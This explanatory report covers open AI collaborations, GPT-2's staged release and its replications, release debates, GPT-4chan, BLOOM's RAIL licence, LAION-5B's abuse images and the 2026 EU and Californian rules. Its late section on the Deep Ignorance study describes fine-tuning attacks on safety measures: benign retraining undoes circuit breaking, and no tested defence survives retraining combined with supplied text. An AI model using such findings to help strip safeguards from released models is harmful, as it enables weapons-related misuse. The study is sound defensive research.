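EleutherAI has produced papers faster since it became an institute. Its members wrote 28 in the 18 months before the change, and the total had passed 200 by late 2026, which implies that the yearly rate roughly doubled. Some of the increase may come from wider collaborations or a looser way of counting, and a small institute can produce papers more easily than it can produce large models.

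### Does an open collaboration need a formal body?

BigScience debated several times whether to form a legal entity. Akiki and colleagues give two reasons for staying informal. Setting up an entity would have taken too long for a project with fixed dates on a supercomputer, and industry employees could take part more easily as individuals than if their managers had to approve membership of a consortium. But some companies' lawyers were wary of a project with no legal entity, and the project had no way to pay anyone.

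Informal cooperation also worked well between the chess programs. In early 2021 the Leela and Stockfish teams published identical pledges to join forces, but according to Leela Chess Zero they hadn't managed to arrange anything more formal. Stockfish began using Leela's data after a Leela developer who was looking for an April Fools' joke thought of training a Stockfish-style network on that data. This required only an open licence and a developer's curiosity, because neither team needed the other's staff or money.

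A formal organization is most useful when a project needs the same people for years or has to pay for things other than computing. EleutherAI trained its largest model without one, so a single replication doesn't require incorporation. But it lost founders and core members soon afterwards, and salaries let it keep a research programme going. BigScience avoided the same problem partly by ending after a year and a half and partly by borrowing staff from Hugging Face, which was already a formal organization. Leela Chess Zero has lasted since 2018 by giving volunteers a task that their computers can run unattended.

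## Two student replications of GPT-2 and their opposite decisions on release

In June 2019, OpenAI was withholding the full version of GPT-2. On 6 June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who co-founded EleutherAI a year later, announced that he had trained a copy of the model and planned to publish it. A week later he decided not to. That August, two students at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2.

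### Why OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. The decision was also a kind of practice, since OpenAI expected that AI researchers would eventually need rules for publishing risky work. People in biotechnology and computer security had long debated such rules.

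Under the staged release, OpenAI would publish one size of the model, watch how people used it, and then decide whether to release the next. It considered how easily users could get coherent text from each size and how soon someone else was likely to publish an equivalent. One reason it gave for releasing the second size in May was that many groups could already train an equally good model.

| Month in 2019 | Model released | Published with it |
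|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters (first given as 117 million) | Research paper |
| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training text |
| August | 774 million | Report on social effects, template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Meanwhile, four outside research groups studied the unreleased versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises their contract with OpenAI. The groups had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

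The day after OpenAI's February announcement, Howard estimated that copying GPT-2 would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. OpenAI's previous model had taken a month to train on eight GPUs, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he reasoned that eighty rented GPUs could train it in a month. Howard thought delaying the release would give people at least a couple of months to prepare, much as security researchers warn a company about a flaw before publishing it. But he considered a foreign government the most likely abuser, and a government could easily afford a copy, while many of the people who might help expose its campaigns could not. He didn't know whether this concern outweighed the benefit of the delay.

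Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang wrote that a tool for deception loses much of its power once people know it exists, as happened with Photoshop, whereas secrecy makes sense for a bomb because knowing about bombs doesn't protect anyone. Zhang also wanted outsiders to be able to check OpenAI's claims, and suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date if it needed a delay.

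The Stanford student Eric Zelikman replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He doubted that the public could adapt to fake text as easily as to fake photos, because photos mostly support what people say, while text is how they say it. He worried most about fake grassroots support. Investigators had spotted fake comments against net neutrality in the United States because the comments followed almost identical templates, and GPT-2 could make every comment different. Zelikman conceded that someone would probably put a copy of the model online within a few months. He still supported OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model, partly because researchers could use a fairly harmless case to work out rules for more dangerous ones.

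All three expected determined groups to copy GPT-2 whatever OpenAI did. Their disagreement was about what a few months' delay was worth.

### How Leahy trained his copy

Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich and had never used TPUs or built a transformer. The TensorFlow Research Cloud, a Google programme for researchers, lent him TPUs for free. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) recalls that whenever he ran short, he mentioned it to the programme's staff, who usually gave him what he asked for without a formal application. He ended up with a large TPU cluster that he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's machine.

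The final training run took about a week, with interruptions. Leahy worked around 200 hours on the project, mostly in April and May 2019, and spent 600 to 800 euros of his own money on collecting the training text and testing the code. He then published the code, some samples and an 11,000-word essay defending his plan to release the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He asked readers to try to change his mind.

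### The copy was much weaker than GPT-2

Leahy had announced the model before testing it properly. In his *Addendum*, he admits he let training text leak into his test data, used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand, and generated the published samples with a version from about halfway through training. OpenAI then helped him evaluate the model. The table gives the perplexities, where lower is better. The middle column comes from OpenAI's GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019).

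| Test | Leahy's copy, 1.5 billion parameters | OpenAI's smallest GPT-2, 124 million | OpenAI's full GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 (Wikipedia articles) | 43.79 | 29.41 | 18.67 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 109.47 | 35.13 | 8.63 |
| PTB (newspaper text) | 202.29 | 65.85 | 36.51 |

Leahy's model did worse on all three tests than even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone had been able to download since February.

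Leahy had at least as much hardware as OpenAI and a network of the same design and size, so the difference must come from how he trained it. OpenAI left some settings out of its paper, and Leahy was unsure about the learning-rate schedule and the use of dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent memorisation. He also replaced OpenAI's optimiser, Adam, with Adafactor because the extra values Adam stores for each weight didn't fit in his TPUs' memory. He collected his own text from links on Reddit and fed the model long passages more often than short ones.

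With so many changes at once, it is impossible to tell from the scores which one made the model worse. Leahy believed he had found the fault and could easily fix it, but he chose not to try. His method of gathering text is a less likely cause, because the Brown students later built a working model with text they had also gathered from Reddit links and extracted with the same software library. Unlike Leahy, they took most of their settings from another group's working model. As with Leela Chess Zero, tested settings seem to have mattered more than extra hardware.

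### Why Leahy decided not to release it

OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately after his announcement. He talked for an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, who told him about the possible dangers and convinced him that OpenAI had debated the decision more than its announcement suggested. He still wasn't persuaded to keep the model private, but he changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

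On 13 June, Leahy explained the reversal in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He still stood by most of his first essay, including its doubts about OpenAI's decision. But he had come to think that "this isn't just about GPT2", because someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model and researchers needed shared safety norms before then. Careers and market share depend on publishing first, and few researchers will delay a release for safety if they also face ridicule or see a rival publish anyway. Leahy therefore wanted people to respect each other's safety concerns even when those concerns turned out to be wrong.

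A smaller, practical reason was that someone could train his weak model into a strong one with less compute than starting from scratch would take.

In an online discussion of the essay, one commenter argued that Leahy had given up nothing, because the model didn't work, and that withholding it let him feel part of history. Leahy agreed that the decision was mostly symbolic. He said that learning that the model didn't work had, if anything, tempted him to release it, since most of the safety concerns no longer applied. His account is believable, but the commenter was right that supporting a norm by withholding a broken model takes little sacrifice. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether someone would withhold a valuable one.

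Others in the discussion thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before announcing a deadline. But a conversation with Shlegeris changed Leahy's mind, and Shlegeris confirmed that it wouldn't have happened without the public announcement.

### OpenGPT-2

The Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their model in August, soon after OpenAI published its 774-million-parameter version. *OpenGPT-2* (2019) describes the project as the work of two master's students with no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a model built at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI to generate and detect fake news, and barely changed its settings.

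Gokaslan and colleagues collected their training text from pages linked in Reddit posts with more than three upvotes. They removed Wikipedia, which many tests draw on, along with near-duplicates and documents shorter than 128 tokens. OpenAI had not published its own cleaning rules, and samples it released later included much shorter documents. Despite these differences, Gokaslan and colleagues report "similar perplexities over most datasets", a much closer match to GPT-2 than Leahy's.

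The students valued the computing at about $50,000, the same as Howard's February estimate. Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud provided it for free, as it had for Leahy's attempt to copy the model OpenAI was withholding. The students added that this did not mean Google endorsed their views.

Gokaslan and colleagues gave two reasons for publishing the weights. They argued that if two newcomers could copy GPT-2, many others could too, so withholding it offered little protection. They also considered large language models the best tools for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help those trying to detect it. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* quotes Cohen as saying that the release would also let everyone join the conversation about security.

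### Did easy copying make withholding pointless?

The students were right that capable people could replicate GPT-2. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the Brown replication as proof that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have done the same.

But "enough skill and computing power" excludes many people. The Brown students had $50,000 of free computing, working code from Grover and two professors as co-authors, and Leahy's attempt failed with similar hardware. Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment, and found that those who discussed misusing GPT-2 showed little understanding of machine learning. They couldn't have trained a copy, though some might have downloaded one. OpenAI therefore expected its staged release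 to hinder mainly people with low or moderate skills, and the Brown replication doesn't refute that.

Public weights may not have helped such people much either. Clark writes in *Import AI 375* (2024) that OpenAI had pictured adversaries as skilled and well-funded as itself, and that few exist. He thinks the more annoying and disruptive uses of AI grew only once products such as ChatGPT made the technology very easy to use.

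### Did release help with detection?

Gokaslan and colleagues took the detection argument from Grover's developers, who had found that a text generator was the best detector of its own output. OpenAI's tests on GPT-2 partly contradicted this. The best detector was based on RoBERTa, a model designed to analyse text rather than write it, and beat a GPT-2 model of the same size. It classified about 95 per cent of texts correctly in a test where half were genuine.

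To train such a detector, researchers need samples of the model's writing, and OpenAI had been publishing those since May, about 250,000 for each size and setting. Much of the work on detection could therefore go ahead without the weights. But training GPT-2 further on a particular kind of text changes how it writes, which can fool a detector. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's simpler methods dropped from about 84 to 76 per cent when the model had been trained further on Amazon reviews. Outsiders need the weights to produce and study such altered versions, so the students had a point about this harder part of the problem.

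Detection was still too unreliable to use alone. Suppose GPT-2 writes 1,000 of the 100,000 posts on a website, and a detector is wrong about 5 per cent of both human and machine posts. It catches 950 machine-written posts but also flags 4,950 human ones, so about five out of six flagged posts were written by people. OpenAI thought that a practical system would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. A detector that accurate would catch 999 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 99 human ones.

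### What the lack of misuse proves

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019 and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had not seen anyone writing the software to do it. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't see everything and knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

This finding doesn't settle the dispute, because either side could have predicted it. There would be no misuse to find if the model was harmless, and if it was dangerous, the delay might have prevented misuse. The public had no full-size GPT-2 for most of those nine months. OpenGPT-2 had been available for less than three months, which left little time for misuse to appear.

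OpenAI's partners produced better evidence. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. So the model OpenAI was still withholding after August wrote stories that were barely more convincing than those of the version it had just released. But a group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make GPT-2 generate extremist propaganda, although it did not show that anyone was attempting this.

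Later events suggest that OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2 itself. According to Clark, every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened by 2024, but mostly with much better models released much later, and with less serious effects than OpenAI had expected. Clark had helped write the original announcement, so he was admitting errors in his own side's predictions. His account supports the Brown students' decision more than OpenAI's.

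That admission doesn't necessarily refute Leahy's argument for better norms, since he never claimed that GPT-2 was especially dangerous. His argument depends on whether researchers became more willing to wait before releasing models. Some did in 2019. Grover's developers initially held back their largest versions, Hugging Face kept some models private, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a model the same size as one OpenAI had already published. But Clark suspects that the slow release also provoked copies from people who wanted to prove OpenAI wrong, and that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had just published the model. He names OpenGPT-2, Grover and Salesforce's CTRL. Grover is an odd example, given its developers' caution. OpenGPT-2 is a better one, since its full title ends "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too".

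### One release can undo everyone else's restraint

When several groups have the same model, it becomes public as soon as one of them publishes it. If each of n groups independently has a probability p of publishing, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five groups decide independently and each has a 20 per cent chance of releasing the model, the chance that at least one releases it is 67 per cent, even though each will probably hold back. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a related problem the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a group can act alone, the member who most underestimates the harm decides for everyone.

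Leahy's norms were an attempt to reduce the chance that each group would release its model. If they cut it from 20 to 5 per cent, the chance of a release by any of five groups would fall to 23 per cent. One group's public refusal might also persuade others. But the number of groups grows as computing gets cheaper, and with 20 groups the chance of a release would be 64 per cent even at 5 per cent each. Clark estimated in 2024 that training GPT-2, which had cost perhaps $50,000 in 2019, would now cost about $250. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put it at around $20. At such prices, a norm of restraint can delay the first public copy but can't prevent it for long.

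The Brown release gave the public a model of that size a little over two months after Leahy decided to withhold his, so his decision no longer limited access. It also left OpenAI with little to protect by withholding its own model, and other groups published still larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, explaining that it wanted to give other developers an example of a complete staged release, which was by then the main purpose the delay served.

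Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the effect of one group's decision often depends on what other groups decide, and they urged laboratories to talk to each other before publishing. They had largely failed to find out how far other replication efforts had got. Gokaslan and colleagues, in turn, tried several times without success to ask GPT-2's developers about the model and its evaluation. But Leahy got an hour with three of OpenAI's staff after announcing a release date.

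## How EleutherAI, BigScience and LAION decided what to release

In 2019, one or two students could decide whether to publish a copy of GPT-2. The collaborations that followed had to decide as groups. EleutherAI published its models with almost no conditions, while BigScience attached a list of forbidden uses to BLOOM. LAION published links to billions of web images and later had to withdraw them.

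### EleutherAI's case for release

In 2021, when EleutherAI still hoped to train a model the size of GPT-3, it answered its critics in a short essay, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* It accepted that the safety concerns were reasonable and that release involved a trade-off, but was "quite certain" that publishing would do more good than harm.

The first argument for release was that it would help safety research. An API returns only text, so researchers who want to know how a model produces its answers need the weights. Some abilities also appear only in large models, which few academics could train. EleutherAI thought the first AI able to transform society might be a scaled-up version of existing language models, and it wanted outsiders to study such models before more dangerous ones arrived. The group was confident that a copy of GPT-3 would not cause a catastrophe, because GPT-3 itself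 had not caused one.

EleutherAI also said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because nobody could know what it might do. That is about 5,700 times GPT-3's size, so the example doesn't help decide whether to release a model ten times larger than GPT-3. The reasoning is more useful, because it supports releasing a model when others have already run something similar without disaster and withholding one that goes far beyond anything tested.

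The second argument was that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 occurred when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed that simply scaling up a known design worked. Companies with enough money could then build their own versions, and EleutherAI listed several that had, including Huawei with PanGu-α and Naver with HyperCLOVA. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1 per cent of bad actors to cause nearly all the harm, and thought trying to keep the technology from them was futile.

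The figure of 99 per cent was a guess, but the record supports this argument for large organisations. EleutherAI cited OpenAI's estimate that its lead over replications would be about six months at best, and DeepMind finished a better model in seven months. The argument is weaker for everyone else. EleutherAI wrote that if "a bunch of random volunteers on the internet" could build such a model, almost anyone could, but its own volunteers never built one. As with GPT-2, many people who could misuse a downloaded model could not have trained it, so for them the release mattered much more than the paper.

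Third, EleutherAI argued that withholding models would not protect public debate from manipulation, because troll farms were already cheap. It made the same comparison with Photoshop that Hugh Zhang had made in 2019. Leahy had similarly told VentureBeat that convincing digital content would keep getting cheaper whatever EleutherAI did. He accepted that problems such as bias would arise if companies put the models into products without more research, and hoped that academics with access to the weights would do that research.

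Another objection was that open models speed up the race towards more powerful AI. EleutherAI's members replied that their models were too far behind the frontier to contribute much. That reply was reasonable for GPT-NeoX-20B, but it would not apply to an open model that led the field.

Leahy later came to oppose open releases of frontier models. This is only partly a reversal, because the 2021 essay relied on GPT-3's existing record, which a new frontier model lacks. EleutherAI still aims to ensure that the study of large models "is not restricted to a handful of companies", and Biderman told the US Senate forum that OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 had stifled research on its limitations and biases. Both positions can be right about different models. The two sides disagree about how much outside research on the newest models is worth when a mistaken release can't be undone.

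### GPT-4chan

On 3 June 2022, the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published a video about GPT-4chan, a version of EleutherAI's GPT-J that he had trained further on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. Many of the board's users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages, and the model learned to write similar ones. According to The Gradient, Kilcher's bots posted more than 30,000 messages on the board in a few days, half of them within 24 hours. He also put the model's weights on Hugging Face and published code for running it on a server, but not the code for the posting bots.

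EleutherAI had no practical way to stop Kilcher. It had released GPT-J under the Apache licence, which does not restrict what people use a model for, and deleting the original download would not have affected his copy.

Hugging Face had more control because it hosted the new model. Kilcher had contacted the company before uploading it, and an employee later wrote that the company should probably have asked him to wait until it had stronger safeguards. Clem Delangue, the chief executive, explained the company's first decision in *Decision to Post*, a discussion KCramer opened. After much internal debate, Hugging Face had left the model up on condition that its page carried clear warnings and that visitors could not run it there. Delangue called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but thought the model could help researchers study the darker parts of the web.

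Critics pointed out that the main risk came from people downloading the model and using it to post automatically. One of them, the doctor and safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner, recommended the system used for sensitive medical data, where researchers describe their project and sign an agreement before getting access. Hugging Face quickly added a feature for restricting access, and soon afterwards disabled the download entirely. Fortune (2022) reported that people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times by the time Hugging Face first acted, and The Gradient puts the total before removal at over 1,400. One user had put a copy on the Internet Archive, and others shared copies elsewhere.

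Kilcher asked his critics for a concrete harm that people could not already cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. Anyone with his skills could indeed have made the same model from GPT-J. But The Gradient replied that a finished model saves less skilled people most of that work, and that a few days without documented harm prove little. Kilcher could have sent the weights to researchers on request, as he did with the records of the bots' conversations. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reports that 360 people signed a statement condemning the project.

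The case also shows a weakness in EleutherAI's argument, because GPT-3's record could reassure people about GPT-J as released but not about every modified version others might make. Kilcher could afford to adapt GPT-J, but training a similar model from scratch would have cost far more.

### BigScience's charter and licence

BigScience released BLOOM the following month. Its members had written an ethical charter setting out the project's values, but the charter didn't bind outsiders who downloaded the model. They therefore wrote a Responsible AI License, or RAIL, that placed some limits on users. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion opened by yjernite, BigScience says the licence came out of conversations among many participants about how to combine openness with responsibility.

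The BigScience (2022) licence, dated 19 May, lets anyone use, copy, modify and share BLOOM without charge. It forbids a list of uses and requires users to include the same restrictions in any agreement under which they share the model or a version of it. The terms also cover new models trained to imitate BLOOM's output, including smaller models distilled from it.

The *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, as reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, contains 13 restrictions. Users may not use BLOOM to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" or to "impersonate or attempt to impersonate others". They may not publish its text "without expressly and intelligibly disclaiming that the text is machine generated". Other clauses cover discrimination, harm to minors and predictions that someone will commit a crime. The list does not mention weapons, so it covers them only where their use is illegal.

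Some clauses also forbid harmless or useful work. Even a careful hospital may not use BLOOM "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". In the feedback discussion, a researcher objected that the rule on labelling machine-written text would block work on hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text, which could help people evade censorship. The method fails if the text carries a label. BigScience promised to discuss the objection. For a later, general version of the licence, the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* suggests that people whose intended use is harmless but forbidden ask the licensor for permission.

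### Can anyone enforce it?

BLOOM's licence would have forbidden the GPT-4chan experiment, because Kilcher's bots pretended to be people and posted abuse. But to stop such a project, someone has to notice the breach, identify the person responsible and have the legal right to act.

Breaches of a model's licence are hard to detect because a downloaded model runs on private machines. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, support behavioural restrictions but call the tools for detecting breaches "severely lacking". Existing software can recognise licensed code but is much less able to tell what someone is doing with it. BigScience reserved the right to restrict BLOOM remotely if a user broke the terms, but it cannot do this to ordinary weights on someone's hard drive, because they have no connection to BigScience.

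It's also unclear who could sue. The licence names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor, but the project never formed a legal entity. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) considers a case under the general version of the licence in which a company improves a BigScience model and a stranger uses the result to harass someone. He could not tell whether the victim, the company or BigScience could take the stranger to court. The licence requires the company to make the restrictions enforceable, but doesn't clearly require it to enforce them.

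The legal basis is uncertain too. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that model weights probably don't qualify for copyright in the United States. If so, users would not need a copyright licence. BigScience could try to treat the terms as a contract, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it, and someone who got a copy from a third party may not have. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, add that US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that users could reach only through a link.

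By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley had found no model maker that had gone to court to enforce such terms, even though many people had used image models to make fake sexual images of real people, which the models' licences prohibited. San Francisco's City Attorney sued the owners of websites that made such images, but as a public prosecutor rather than a licensor. The closest thing to private enforcement came in 2026, when Meta sent a legal notice to an open-source project called Heretic, which removed its versions of Meta's Llama models, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. Meta is a rich company with its own licence, so its success is weak evidence of what a volunteer group could do with a RAIL.

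The RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement up to each licensor and argues that the restrictions deter misuse even if nobody enforces them. Mitchell agrees that a credible threat can work, but thinks a stronger licence would let victims enforce the terms and require developers to pass on reports of abuse. The threat is most credible to companies, whose lawyers read licences before anyone uses the software, as *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) notes. But the same paper acknowledges that an independent developer may struggle to enforce the terms against a large corporation, and an anonymous harasser has even less reason to fear enforcement.

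Such licences nevertheless spread. BLOOM's RAIL became the basis for the licence of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. By May 2025, licences with behavioural restrictions covered 12.1 per cent of licensed models on Hugging Face, while conventional open-source licences covered 61.5 per cent. Chae and colleagues found that 21.2 per cent of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026 had an acceptable-use policy.

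### Why critics say it isn't open source

The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) standard definition of open-source software prohibits discrimination against fields of endeavour, so a licence cannot allow research but forbid medical advice. The free-software movement likewise insists that people be free to run a program for any purpose. BLOOM's licence fails both standards because it restricts how the model can be used, however sensible those restrictions are. Kluwer Copyright Blog (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about RAIL terms in general.

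Developers often combine software from many sources, and use restrictions can prevent this because some licences, such as the GPL, forbid adding restrictions to the combined work. Under a conventional licence, users also don't have to judge whether a project counts as, say, exploiting a vulnerable group.

According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, BigScience accepted that openness and responsible use could conflict, but argued that a licence could balance them. The RAIL Initiative uses "open" to mean that people can get the model free of charge and redistribute it. *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, the Open Source Initiative's summary of a debate that included RAIL's advocates, reports that some participants suggested calling such models "responsible source" instead. BLOOM is an open-weight model under either name. The change would settle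 the dispute over the name, but not the dispute over whether the restrictions are worthwhile.

### How LAION built its dataset

LAION faced a different problem because its main product was training data. OpenAI had kept CLIP's image-text training pairs private, so LAION's volunteers gathered their own from Common Crawl. Web pages often include a short description of each image, called alt text, for blind readers and for cases where the image doesn't load. The volunteers' software collected the image addresses and descriptions, downloaded the images and discarded very small files and very short descriptions.

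Many of the remaining descriptions were useless, such as file names or advertising. LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to find the good ones. CLIP converts an image into one list of numbers, a, and a text into another, b, and the similarity between them is

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom divides out their lengths. A score near 1 means the lists point in almost the same direction. Schuhmann and colleagues kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28. For other languages, they used a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.26. This left LAION-5B with about 5.8 billion pairs.

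LAION's released dataset contains links to images and their descriptions, while the images stay on their original websites. This let a small group publish a collection far too large for it to host. The similarity test used to filter the data checks only whether a description fits its image, so an illegal image with an accurate description passes.

### The abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a report by its chief technologist, David Thiel. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. According to the observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the investigation relied mainly on tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which compare a fingerprint of each image with fingerprints of known abuse images held by child-protection organisations.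 The researchers did not look at the images. They sent matches to the American and Canadian child-protection centres, and the Canadian centre confirmed them where possible.

Stanford's investigation of LAION-5B found more than 3,000 suspected abuse images. It confirmed 1,008 of them, or about one in every 5.8 million entries, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online*. The true number was probably higher because Stanford checked only part of the dataset, as SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) notes, and because fingerprints detect only images that someone has already reported.

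The Stanford group told Fortune (2023) that even such a small share of the billions of training pictures probably influenced what image generators could produce. It also said that using the images repeated the abuse of real victims, some of whom appeared several times. The second claim doesn't depend on how the model behaves, but the first is hard to test because a generator can also combine what it learned from legal images of children with what it learned from adult pornography.

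LAION had received warnings. 404 Media found public messages in which its leaders discussed whether their software might have collected abuse images. According to an account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, someone reported a suspicious entry on Hugging Face in August 2022. One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead but that they had removed it anyway. LAION did not arrange a systematic check before Stanford did.

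LAION took its datasets offline when the findings came out, citing "an abundance of caution". It reissued LAION-5B in August 2024 with thousands of links removed. The withdrawal did not affect existing copies. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded all the images possessed abuse material unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it. The cleaned list also did not change models already trained on the old one, including Stable Diffusion.

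Publishing LAION-5B's links made the dataset harder to withdraw, but it also allowed Stanford to investigate it. Outsiders still couldn't inspect the pairs OpenAI used for CLIP. The links also helped child-protection groups get images removed from the websites that hosted them. These benefits don't excuse the lack of an earlier check, since LAION could have worked with the same organisations before publishing, as Stanford recommends future projects do.

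### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

EleutherAI's later work tries to keep some dangerous abilities out of the models it releases. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether removing a subject from the training text would keep a model ignorant of it. It focused on biology that might help someone make a weapon, using harmless but related facts as a stand-in.

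The team first had a language model extract technical terms from 24,453 relevant documents. They then flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. In the strict version, they discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42 per cent of the main training set. A more selective version, used for the last phase of training in some models, passed flagged documents to a small classifier that could recognise harmless biology. Running both the term check and the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the compute needed for training.

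The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on the filtered text and one on the unfiltered text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions about the removed material when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

Next, the researchers attacked the models by training them on the missing subject. Earlier safeguards added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, an attack that took 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. Harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a competing safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

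This is strong evidence that never teaching a model something works better than suppressing it later. But the attack used only about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training, and a government or company could use far more. The models were also small by 2025 standards, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied text. They note that a person who can find the right text could often read it without the model's help. The remaining danger is greater if a capable model can combine many sources in ways a novice could not.

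Filtering also has to happen before training. EleutherAI trained its early models on the Pile, which gave biomedical papers extra weight, and nobody can remove that knowledge from the copies people already have. Filtering would probably not have prevented GPT-4chan either, because Kilcher supplied the hateful text himself and imitating its style takes much less knowledge than advanced biology does.

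### What the law requires in 2026

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, including open ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ operations to train. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk. Applied to models discussed earlier, the thresholds give these results:

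| Model | Training compute (operations) | Above 10²³? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 5.7 × 10²² | No | No |
| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

Developers of open general-purpose models below the higher threshold don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. All of them must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models above the threshold lose these exemptions and must also test for serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. For models released before August 2025, the rules apply only from August 2027.

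The exemption requires a free and open-source licence, which raises the dispute over RAIL again. The Commission's guidelines are more lenient than the OSI. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains that they allow "safety-oriented" terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to health, security or safety. Some of BLOOM's restrictions might meet that test, but its blanket ban on medical advice looks less likely to. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

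Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A separate ban on AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, according to the schedule in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

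Two Californian laws affect open releases. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to disclose safety risks, but mainly for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 200 times the compute of Covenant-72B. The California AI Transparency Act requires the developers it covers to embed hidden marks in generated content, to oblige licensees to keep the marking feature, and to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that someone has disabled it. Henderson and Lemley doubt that such licence terms are enforceable in general, and revoking a licence doesn't delete the weights.

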